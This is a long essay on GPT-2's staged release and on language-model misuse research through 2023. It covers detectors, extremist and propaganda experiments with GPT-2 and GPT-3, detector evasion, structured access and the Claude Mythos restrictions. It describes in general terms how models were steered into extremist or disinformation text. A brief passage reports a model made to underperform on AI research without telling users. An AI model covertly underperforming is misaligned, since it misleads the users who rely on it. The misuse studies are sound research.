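OpenAI originally listed the three smaller models at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters. The final release came on 5 November, as Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported. By then other developers had published larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 could no longer keep that level of capability from the public. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* says the company kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

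Between releases, OpenAI shared the larger models with four research groups. Cornell University studied whether people believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. Partners signed an agreement to report on their work every four weeks and to submit any paper to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

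### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell experiments. In the first, they gave the three largest versions of GPT-2 the opening of a New York Times article and had each write 20 continuations. A person then picked the three or four most readable from each set, as a propagandist might. About 66 per cent of respondents found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible, compared with roughly 75 per cent for the two largest versions. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that 72 per cent of one cohort judged GPT-2's articles credible, while 83 per cent judged the real articles credible.

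The second experiment dropped hand-picking because it hides a model's weaker output. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each version, and a program removed stray advertisements and similar text. For each version, 200 people recruited online each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the two larger versions was not statistically significant, though the largest got a few more perfect scores (19 against 14).

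OpenAI treated the small increase from the model it had already published as a reason to release the largest one. But a developer who compares each version only with the previous one could approve many small increases without ever assessing their total.

The experiment was also narrow, as every story was generated from the same sentence about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. In their comments, many respondents said they couldn't follow the story's logic, and one complained that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected fake news, but none wrote that they thought a machine had written the story. People often explained away errors if the story seemed plausible overall, which would help a propagandist whose tool produced fluent text with factual errors.

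### Detectors

If software could reliably recognise GPT-2's writing, platforms could filter it out. OpenAI's simplest detector, which looked at the frequency of words and word pairs, was right 88 per cent of the time for the smallest model's text and 74 per cent for the largest's, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Its accuracy rose to between 93 and 97 per cent when GPT-2 was limited to the 40 most likely words at each step. By November OpenAI had a stronger detector, based on RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. This detector spotted the largest model's text about 95 per cent of the time.

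An accuracy of 95 per cent is still too low for a platform to act on alone. Suppose a site receives a million posts, of which 1 per cent are machine-written. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time about both machine-written and human posts would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written ones. It would also flag 49,500 of the 990,000 human ones, so about five out of every six flagged posts would be written by humans. OpenAI estimated in August that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9 to 99.99 per cent.

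Attackers can also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of its early detectors fell to 76 per cent. Solaiman and colleagues therefore expected platforms to also use signs that do not depend on how well a machine imitates a person, such as how quickly an account produces text or how many accounts share an internet address. Platforms already used such signs against human spammers.

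### Extremist text

At Middlebury's centre on terrorism, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 to their purposes. They collected manifestos, speeches and other texts from white supremacists, jihadist Islamists, anarchists and Marxist-Leninists, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. They then prompted each copy with an unfinished sentence about the greatest danger facing the world. By repeatedly feeding the end of each answer back in as a new prompt, they produced about 50 longer texts per ideology.

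The copies quickly began using the vocabulary of their sources, and a program that sorts documents by topic clearly separated most of the ideologies. In one lapse, the white supremacist copy produced a passage calling for the destruction of Christianity, apparently because one of its source manifestos includes such arguments in order to rebut them.

The Middlebury researchers worried more about the volume of extremist text than about new manifestos. Extremists try to overwhelm discussions under popular videos and in online forums, and a comment written for that purpose needs only the right slant and some connection to the subject. The experiment suggests that generating such comments is feasible. But it measured word choice, which is only a proxy for ideology, and it did not test whether the text would persuade or recruit anyone.

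The researchers also ran the output through a detector built on Grover, a rival model to GPT-2. The detector missed most of the fine-tuned text, but it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, which gave them some hope. They argued that if it flagged even 1 or 2 per cent of a network's posts, an expert would have reason for suspicion. That holds only if the detector wrongly flags much less than 1 per cent of human writing, and their sample was too small to establish that.

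### Looking for misuse

OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised hate campaigns or spread disinformation. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers: people with few skills, people able to program a tool such as a spambot, and well-resourced groups such as those working for states. They found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, mostly soon after the press coverage in February, but this discussion had declined by mid-May. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding. OpenAI found no shared code for malicious use and no large-scale misuse.

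The strength of this evidence depends on how likely OpenAI was to notice misuse. Amateurs tend to ask for help and show off in public, so the lack of such posts on forums is fair evidence that few of them had managed to misuse GPT-2. States and organised criminals do not plan on open forums, and Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. Successful misuse would also have been hard to recognise because the model's text often fooled readers.

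The monitoring also could not show what people would do with the largest model, because the public had only the smaller ones for most of the nine months. And a lack of misuse could mean either that withholding the model had worked or that it had never been necessary. Solaiman and colleagues drew the fairly modest conclusion that less skilled attackers were not as immediate a threat as the team had thought.

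### Charges of hype and harm to science

The decision divided opinion largely by profession. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, many machine learning researchers were critical, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop publication norms, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised academics' complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to keep it back except to attract media attention. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* reports that François Chollet, creator of a widely used machine learning library, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt.

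KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) explained the theory behind the charge, which was that news outlets like stories about dangerous AI, so an organisation that withholds a model gets more coverage and makes its safety work look more valuable. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which had helped write the 2018 report on malicious use, pointed to headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" as the result.

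OpenAI clearly sought attention, but this doesn't settle its motives, because starting a debate about publication norms also requires attention. The claim that GPT-2 was nothing special is weaker. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* cites its results on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a word from the broad context of a passage. The usual measure, perplexity, is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. GPT-2 scored 8.6, compared with a previous record of 99 and human scores between 1 and 2.

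The complaint about openness had more substance. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's study of how AI researchers share risky work, draws on 42 interviews with them. Researchers normally publish their code and models along with a paper, so that others can check the results and build on them. Shevlane says this gives a model "diplomatic immunity", because people treat it as a scientific result and not as a machine that might do harm. OpenAI decided on its own not to treat GPT-2 this way. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that withholding the model would hurt students and academics with the fewest resources. She said it would also do little to stop malicious people from copying the model, since OpenAI's paper and blog post already explained the ideas.

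In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang, an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, argued that society should handle destructive and deceptive technologies differently. Destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, harm people whether or not they know about them, so society has to restrict access. Deceptive technologies lose most of their power once everyone knows they exist. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because people trusted photographs. Photoshop has done limited damage because everyone has heard of it. On this view, the best protection against GPT-2 was to make it widely known.

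The analogy omits a drawback that Brundage and colleagues had pointed out in 2018: awareness of forgery also casts doubt on genuine evidence. Zhang and OpenAI also disagreed less than his title suggests. He accepted that a short delay might be wise for a particularly dangerous deceptive technology if the developer committed to a date. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that the nine months had given the public time to become more sceptical of what they read. Both sides relied on public awareness but disagreed about whether it should come before the model's release or at the same time.

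### Replication

Outsiders soon tested the claim that anyone could copy GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model of the same size and said he would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. In *Addendum*, a note on the decision, he conceded that his version was weaker than the original but argued that releasing it would still have had some effect and would have undermined his message.

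In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of the model. They wrote in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being difficult to replicate, and that they had replicated it with no previous experience in language modelling. Sagar, in *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, wrote that the copy took about $50,000 of computing, which Google provided free. OpenAI had kept its training dataset private, so the students had to rebuild it. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that their version, OpenWebText, was still getting close to 500,000 downloads a month.

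OpenAI had said in its February announcement that some researchers could reproduce the results, and that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and allow time for discussion. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The episode supports Anandkumar's point that a determined attacker could have got the model anyway. Still, six months passed before anyone published a copy of the full-sized version. Leahy's change of mind shows that persuasion could lengthen the delay, although a single developer who refused to hold back a copy would have ended it.

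OpenAI also replied that establishing a habit of caution mattered more than GPT-2 itself. Its researchers Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage said they were being cautious because they were not highly confident the model would do more good than harm. In its announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that it might be wrong, but argued that AI researchers would eventually need norms for publishing risky work, as biotechnology and computer security already had. If so, it made sense to practise on a model whose release would probably not be a disaster. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was not very useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a useful precedent.

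The argument for practising early is hard to refute because it doesn't depend on GPT-2 having been dangerous. But practising early risks raising a false alarm, which can make people less willing to believe the next warning, and much of the field remembered GPT-2 as a false alarm.

### Grover and the case for releasing generators

In May 2019 researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, the model behind the detector that the Middlebury researchers used. It had the same design as GPT-2 and came in similar sizes, but its developers trained it on news. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) used it in *Defending Against Neural Fake News* to argue that releasing a strong text generator helps defend against fake text.

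Grover divides an article into its website, date, authors, headline and body. A user fills in some of these parts and the model writes the rest, so a propagandist could supply a headline linking vaccines to autism and get an article in the style of a chosen newspaper. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, readers' trustworthiness ratings rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. It was worse at imitating reputable news.

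Zellers and colleagues then adapted Grover to detect its own output. After training on 5,000 examples, it was right 92 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for the best of the other detectors. Part of that gap came from size, because the largest Grover had about four times as many parameters as the largest rival. When they compared models with about 350 million parameters on the largest Grover's text, Grover's lead over GPT-2 was smaller, at 80 per cent to 70.

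To avoid nonsense, text generators commonly choose each word from only the most likely ones, which together make up a share *p* of the total probability. People sometimes use less likely words. If each word a person writes has a probability *p* of being among the likely ones, the chance that a text of *n* words contains only likely words is *p* to the power *n*. With *p* at 0.96, the chance for 100 words is less than 2 per cent. A long text with no unlikely words therefore probably came from a machine. To check for this, a detector has to identify the words the generator would have excluded, and the generator's own probabilities are the best guide to those.

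OpenAI's results supported this only in part. Solaiman and colleagues found that RoBERTa, which is not a generator, detected GPT-2's text better than a GPT-2 model of equal capacity did. They also objected that releasing a model is certain to help attackers, while the defence it makes possible is imperfect. Grover's poor performance on Middlebury's fine-tuned text is evidence that the defence is imperfect.

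One result from the Grover experiments favours staged release as a compromise. When Zellers and colleagues gave the detector only a few dozen or a few hundred examples of the largest model's text, it did little better than guessing. Adding several thousand examples from a smaller version raised its accuracy to about 78 per cent. Defenders can therefore get much of the benefit from a smaller model, which a staged release makes public.

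Zellers took a similar approach with Grover, inspired partly by OpenAI's. In *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient, he wrote that his team had made the smaller versions public and shared the largest with more than 30 research groups that had applied for it. He thought the danger was limited for the time being, because a propagandist would still need a lot of human labour to keep the text on message, and because a serious adversary could afford to train a bigger model than Grover, which had cost $35,000. He was uneasy about having set the access rules unilaterally and wanted the research community to agree on norms, perhaps by letting reviewers vote on whether a model should go public.

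### A voluntary measure by one company

On the four questions, GPT-2 resembles the concerns of 2023 in some respects and differs from them in others. The threat was misuse. Solaiman and colleagues also studied bias, but it was not the main reason for withholding anything. OpenAI worried about the model because it was general-purpose. The company responded by deciding what to publish and signing private contracts with partners, rather than through national or international measures.

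OpenAI decided what counted as too risky, chose who would study the question and could have stopped at any time. Under this arrangement, a partner might fear losing access after publishing something unflattering. There is no evidence that this happened with GPT-2, and the Middlebury results were not flattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" or federal auditors decide which outsiders got early access. A neutral board would remove the concern that partners were holding back criticism to keep their access.

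OpenAI's one recommendation to governments in 2019 was to monitor the capabilities of AI systems and their effects on society more systematically. Clark, then its policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, looked back on the episode five years later in *GPT2 five years on*. He still thought this advice was right but was less sure about the rest. In passages quoted in Willison's *GPT-2 five years later* (2024), Clark compared forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and badly wrong about when. He also warned that governments rarely give back powers once they have them. Willison noted that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for about $20.

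### From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

A few developers copied OpenAI in 2019. The language-technology company Hugging Face kept some of its models private, and the startup AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. The practice then faded. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through a controlled service, and most leading companies came to rely on testing a model and adding safeguards before releasing it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Irene Solaiman, lead author on OpenAI's report, describes a staged release that failed. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days.

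In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of what it could do in cyberattacks. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others, for defensive work. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the newsletter The Batch, says the aim was to find and patch flaws in the software behind banks, hospitals and power grids before attackers had equally capable models. As with GPT-2, one company chose to restrict a general-purpose model because of the threat of misuse.

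Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger for Mythos Preview than OpenAI had for GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI had samples of prose, a review generator and, later, surveys of how believable people found the text. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts. Software maintainers can also check a bug for themselves and fix it, which was not possible with a forecast about fake news. The Decoder also quotes people outside Anthropic, such as the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who had noticed AI-generated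 security reports suddenly improve from worthless to real.

Delaying Mythos also had a clearer use than delaying GPT-2. In 2019 OpenAI hoped that researchers would build detectors and that readers would grow more sceptical, but neither process had an obvious end, whereas a patch fixes a particular flaw. Zhang's distinction also separates the two cases, because public awareness does not protect a computer with an unpatched flaw. The main argument for releasing GPT-2 therefore does not apply to Mythos.

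The argument from replication returned in an opinion column at RubicOnline, which cites a study in which the security firm AISLE ran the vulnerabilities from Anthropic's announcement through eight small, cheap models. All eight detected them. This suggests that some of the capability was already widely available. But recognising a flaw that someone has already located is much easier than finding it in a large body of code, and writing a working exploit is a further step.

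Commentators quickly compared the two cases, but The Decoder's long comparison quotes nobody at Anthropic citing GPT-2 as a precedent. The cases are linked by Clark, Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later helped found Anthropic. In 2024, while working at Anthropic, Clark had written about the lessons of GPT-2, but he cautioned against acting on early forecasts as much as he argued for withholding models. Willison, who had publicised Clark's reflections, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to build buzz, but he expected that this time the caution was justified.

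The restriction on Mythos-class models lasted about two months. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and the related Claude Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. OpenAI had separated its public and restricted versions by size, but Anthropic did not. *Behold Mythos!*, from The Batch, reports that Fable 5 came with safeguards that refuse certain requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity or pass them to a less capable model. Anthropic had also made the model perform worse on some AI research without telling users. After an outcry from developers and researchers, it agreed to notify them whenever a safeguard took effect.

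## Research on language-model misuse from 2019 to 2022

The argument over misuse continued after OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November 2019. Over the next three years, researchers developed a theory of when publishing AI research is dangerous and measured how well GPT-3 could write propaganda, while OpenAI tried to prevent misuse of a commercial language model. Misuse research before ChatGPT was narrow, since most of it concerned text meant to deceive or persuade and many of the same people took part in it.

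### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) pointed out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that both sides in the GPT-2 dispute had borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the security field's term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. One of the students who copied GPT-2 used the same comparison against OpenAI, because security researchers often wait only about a month before telling the public. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they were, but like the developers of Grover, he saw the danger as a reason for openness.

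Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether this reasoning works outside computer security. They considered only deliberate misuse and set aside the other benefits of open science, so their analysis is one input to a decision about whether to publish.

Publishing research helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have discovered it or learned it from other attackers. Whether they can use it depends on how well they follow research and how much more money and expertise an attack would take. Even defensive research can help them, for example if they study a detector to learn how to evade it.

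Shevlane and Dafoe expected publication to matter most to attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. More skilled attackers are better able to use published research but less likely to need it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a novice has a 95 per cent chance of failing to find a technique alone and a 5 per cent chance of being able to apply it. Publication then makes the difference in about 5 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.05). The result is the same for an expert with the two figures reversed, but it is 36 per cent for someone in between, with 60 per cent for each. Publishing code also helps less skilled attackers, and publishing a model's weights helps those who can't afford to train one.

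Shevlane and Dafoe thought that researchers deciding whether to publish a risky paper should ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. Researchers sometimes say that such a paper makes little difference because another group will soon publish the same result. The two thought researchers should disregard this argument, because otherwise every group could use it as an excuse.

Publication can alert defenders to a threat or give them ideas for a remedy. How much this helps depends on what they already knew, whether they can use the new knowledge, how many more people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to put into effect. These factors usually favour publishing a software flaw, but they give less support to publishing research on AI that imitates people.

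| Question | Flaw in software | AI that imitates people |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have the knowledge anyway? | Often, because people find new flaws all the time | Some states might, but many other attackers lack the talent and computing power |
| Would defenders have it anyway? | Often not, because a program can hide many flaws | Often, because the misuse may be obvious and large platforms employ AI researchers |
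| Is there a good remedy? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Often not, because the weakness is a normal part of social life |
| Can the remedy spread? | Yes, through automatic updates | Only slowly, if many people have to change their habits |

Their main reason for not applying the norms of computer security to AI is that remedies are hard to find. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Physical systems can be just as hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

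Defenders could try to detect synthetic speech and text, but attackers can train their systems to evade a detector. When Grover's developers removed the articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many new examples. Detection may also be impractical. Catching cloned voices, for example, might require monitoring people's phone calls.

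Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would. They based this on a comparison of fields and did not measure any of the factors. Their conclusion applies best to AI that imitates people, and less well to a model such as Claude Mythos Preview, which finds flaws that people can patch.

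### GPT-3 as a controlled service

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 could often perform a new task after being given a few examples in the user's prompt. OpenAI kept the model's weights private and provided access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sent text to OpenAI's computers and received the model's continuation.

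OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice: sales would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such large models themselves, and an API would make it easier to respond to misuse. The company's commercial interests and safety concerns favoured the same policy, so the decision is weak evidence of how seriously OpenAI took misuse.

The controls were fairly strict at first. Developers had to apply for access, then pass a review before launching a product. OpenAI asked how open-ended the product was, who would use it and how the developer would deal with misuse. It promised to cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for harassment, deception, radicalisation, spam or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It was most wary of products that let people generate large amounts of text on any subject.

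*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the arrangement and set out a theory of it. Shevlane started from the idea that a trained model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use. Under structured access, a developer lets people use the tool without giving them enough information to rebuild or alter it. Brundage and colleagues had sketched something similar in 2018 as central access licensing.

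Shevlane thought that publishing only part of a model was a poor way to prevent misuse, because there may be no amount of information that permits the good uses and rules out the bad ones. For example, researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often gave offensive answers, so they published it without the final piece of code needed to produce text. People could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, and then they could use all of it. Shevlane put GPT-2's staged release in the same category. The smaller versions were worse at writing in general, not only at writing fake news, and anyone who had them could modify them.

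Structured access needs two sets of controls. The first set, use controls, limits who can use a model and for what. A developer can build these into the model or into the service around it, for example by vetting customers, limiting how much text they can generate and watching for violations. The second set, modification and reproduction controls, stops people from getting around those limits by retraining the model or copying it. Keeping the weights on the developer's own computers prevents much of this, and quotas make it harder to train an imitation on the model's answers.

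OpenAI's rules for chatbots are an example of how the controls worked together. The company did not want customers to build chatbots with no limits on topic, but it was likely to accept one limited to mathematics. A customer could build one by placing a few sample questions and answers before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declines to discuss politics, and GPT-3 would probably follow the pattern. OpenAI could see the text sent to its computers, so it could in theory notice if the customer later removed the restriction. It could also change its rules or cut the customer off, which is impossible once people have their own copies of a model.

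These measures can stop a customer from removing safeguards and can make large-scale abuse slower and easier to notice, but they do not constrain an attacker who can train a comparable model or obtain one elsewhere.

Brundage and colleagues had already noted the objection that such an arrangement concentrates power in a few companies. Those companies also have a commercial interest in the outcome and may not have to account for their decisions. Shevlane replied that others could set the rules. Governments could regulate access to AI much as they regulate alcohol, by banning sales to certain people and requiring the seller to enforce the ban, as shops must do with minors. An independent organisation might also host models from many developers and decide who could use them.

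He also doubted that open release spreads power widely, because it lets people use a model as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. Those who already have power may also benefit most. Employers, for example, can install AI to monitor their staff, who can't do the same to them. These are good reasons for doubt, but structured access still gives power to a company, and the outside rules that might limit that power were only a proposal. OpenAI was both writing the rules for GPT-3 and selling access to it.

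### The misuse that OpenAI saw

Experience with the GPT-3 API provided some of the first evidence of how people misused a language model in practice. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, reports that the company had detected and stopped "hundreds of actors" who tried to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and, with its programming model Codex, for malware. But people tried to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

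OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's output because past propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study showed that the limits did little to reduce violations of OpenAI's rules. The company came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger.

This evidence corrected a bias in earlier research, which had focused on propaganda. But OpenAI could count only the misuse it noticed, as when it monitored GPT-2. Its screening may also have deterred some people from applying. The company did not publish figures for each kind of misuse, though it said it was looking for ways to share statistics.

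By March 2022 OpenAI was confident enough in its monitoring to end the waiting list for its API and let people in supported countries sign up directly. Later that year it published *Best practices for deploying language models* with two other developers, Cohere and AI21 Labs. The three companies called on developers to document their models' weaknesses and publish what they learned about misuse.

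### Experiments with extremist text and disinformation

The Middlebury researchers who had tested GPT-2 on extremist writing were among the first outsiders to use the API. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) found that getting extremist text from GPT-3 took far less work. Getting GPT-2 to write manifestos had taken 10 to 12 hours of fine-tuning, and the resulting model could write little else. With GPT-3, they only had to put a few examples in the prompt.

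Researchers asked GPT-3 about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a satanic cabal that secretly controls the world. Without examples, GPT-3 gave mostly neutral, factual answers, including that there was no evidence that the movement's anonymous leader was a military intelligence official. After the researchers added three sample answers in a believer's voice, it answered that he was one. It also generated forum discussions between several neo-Nazis, and antisemitic comments in Russian when instructed in English.

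To limit cherry-picking, McGuffie and Newhouse used the output from their first or second attempt at each prompt. They judged it against four features of online radicalisation, such as whether it helped to create a strong group identity or made a movement look large and active. But they did not give scores or show the text to readers. The tests are good evidence that GPT-3 made extremist writing easier to produce, but they do not show whether that writing would radicalise anyone. The researchers called for a survey on how believable and effective such text was. They thought OpenAI's safeguards were strong and worried more about unregulated copies of the model.

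CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, a 2021 study by Ben Buchanan and colleagues, showed readers machine-written text and tested GPT-3 on the tasks involved in a disinformation campaign. The model needed little help to write many short messages on a theme such as climate change denial. It could expand a headline into a slanted story, and fine-tuning made the results more consistent. It also imitated QAnon posts easily, though the researchers couldn't tell how potential followers would respond. With a person guiding and editing it, GPT-3 produced messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups within minutes, often using stereotypes and racist language.

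The researchers also had GPT-3 rewrite five Associated Press articles to favour one side. In one rewritten story about the attack on the US Capitol, President Trump was "saddened and disappointed" by the violence, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2021), which covered a talk by two of the researchers. The rewritten articles scored lower for authenticity than the originals.

For the survey, GPT-3 wrote short arguments for and against withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan and imposing sanctions on China, and the researchers selected which to use. After people read five messages against sanctions, the share who opposed sanctions doubled. Dunhill (2021), in *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*, reports that 63 per cent of readers found the messages at least somewhat convincing, rising to 70 per cent when the messages matched their existing views. Dunhill gives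 the sample size as 1,171 Americans, while Infosecurity Magazine gives it as about 1,700 participants.

The doubling is a large relative change, but a group that doubles can still be small. People also answered soon after reading one side of the argument, on distant foreign policy questions about which many may not have had firm opinions. CSET called its results a low-end estimate because a hostile government would have more resources and fewer scruples. That is plausible for the quantity of text but less clear for persuasion, since the researchers had already picked out the better messages.

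The CSET researchers did not expect GPT-3 to replace human propagandists. The Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that interfered in the 2016 US election, employed hundreds of people. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes their view that "no currently existing autonomous system could replace the entirety of the IRA". Andrew Lohn, one of the researchers, said that a large campaign would cost too much for a lone hacker but not for a powerful state. It would also need many social media accounts. CSET therefore recommended that defenders look for networks of fake accounts instead of trying to tell whether a machine wrote a particular post.

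### Misuse in general surveys of risk

By 2021, broad surveys of language-model risks also regularly covered misuse. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sorted 21 risks into six areas. One area, malicious uses, covered four risks: disinformation, fraud, code for cyberattacks or weapons, and illegitimate surveillance and censorship. The other areas were discrimination, leaks of private information, false information, the effects of talking with humanlike chatbots, and economic and environmental harm.

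The survey updated Brundage and colleagues' 2018 analysis of the economics of fraud. Mass emails were already so cheap to send that a language model could hardly lower the cost. The expensive part was having a person take over the conversation once a victim replied. Weidinger and colleagues pointed out that a model could handle the first few exchanges, identify the most gullible people and pass only them to the human scammer.

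They labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated". Disinformation, fraud and malicious code were anticipated, while false medical advice was observed. They knew that automated accounts had already flooded a 2017 US consultation on internet regulation, but this did not show that large language models were making such campaigns worse. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks built on a later version of this taxonomy, lists cheaper disinformation as observed.

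Weidinger and colleagues left out risks that depended on superintelligence or on capabilities several years away. Their survey is therefore a clear example of work on general-purpose models that addressed near-term misuse without assuming AGI.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a survey by more than 100 researchers at Stanford, has a section on misuse that takes up four of its roughly 160 pages, excluding references, compared with six for inequity and fairness and six for the environment. Other sections also touch on misuse, so the page count somewhat understates the attention it received.

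The Stanford researchers expected the cost of propaganda to fall. One Russian operation aimed at Americans had a budget of 12.2 million dollars in 2017, and a later one paid American freelancers 75 to 200 dollars an article. With a good model, a propagandist could hire a few editors to correct its mistakes instead of paying writers. Adapting a message to different audiences would also be cheaper. In 2016 Russian operatives repackaged the same arguments about Syria for Black Lives Matter activists and Texan secessionists, which took a lot of work by hand.

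The survey cites Shevlane and Dafoe but is more favourable to releasing models. The Stanford researchers reasoned that governments and other sophisticated attackers could build their own, so release mainly helps less capable people who want to write spam or fake reviews or cheat in tests. They judged that the benefits of outside scrutiny and new applications outweighed those harms. Shevlane and Dafoe had warned against concentrating on the most capable attackers. The disagreement is therefore about how much harm moderately skilled attackers could do. Spam and fake reviews are tolerable, but the benefits of release would no longer outweigh the harms if a model made it easier for the same people to build weapons.

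### Predictions about propaganda

The last major study of the period, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023), appeared in January 2023, about six weeks after ChatGPT, but most of the work was done earlier. It drew on a workshop that OpenAI, CSET and the Stanford Internet Observatory held with 30 experts in October 2021. Participants included Brundage and Shahar Avin, who had chaired the 2017 workshop behind the report on malicious use, and Alex Newhouse and Connor Leahy, who had both worked with GPT-2 in 2019. The workshop's date and participants are good evidence that this line of research began before ChatGPT.

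The study concerns influence operations, which are covert or deceptive efforts to sway public opinion. Goldstein and colleagues were highly confident that propagandists would find language models useful, but much less sure how they would use them. The researchers expected lower costs to attract more propagandists and to favour firms that run campaigns for hire. They also expected larger campaigns, and thought one-to-one chatbots might become a new tactic. Models would help propagandists write more convincing messages for people whose language or culture they did not know. Campaigns would also be harder to uncover, since investigators often find them by spotting the same text under many names, and a model can word every post differently.

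To find countermeasures, Goldstein and colleagues divided a propaganda operation into four steps: someone builds a capable model, the propagandist gets access to it, the messages reach people, and people believe them. Developers could make models whose output is easier to detect, or restrict access to them. Social media companies could require proof that a real person is behind an account, and schools and other institutions could teach people to judge sources. The researchers didn't endorse any particular measure and thought no single one would be enough.

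Most of these measures were for companies and national governments to take. One was government control over access to AI hardware. Goldstein and colleagues also suggested that a coalition of states might agree not to use language models for propaganda and penalize those that did. But they listed this among the unknowns that would shape the threat, and did not propose a treaty or an institution to bring it about.

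### What later evidence shows about AI propaganda

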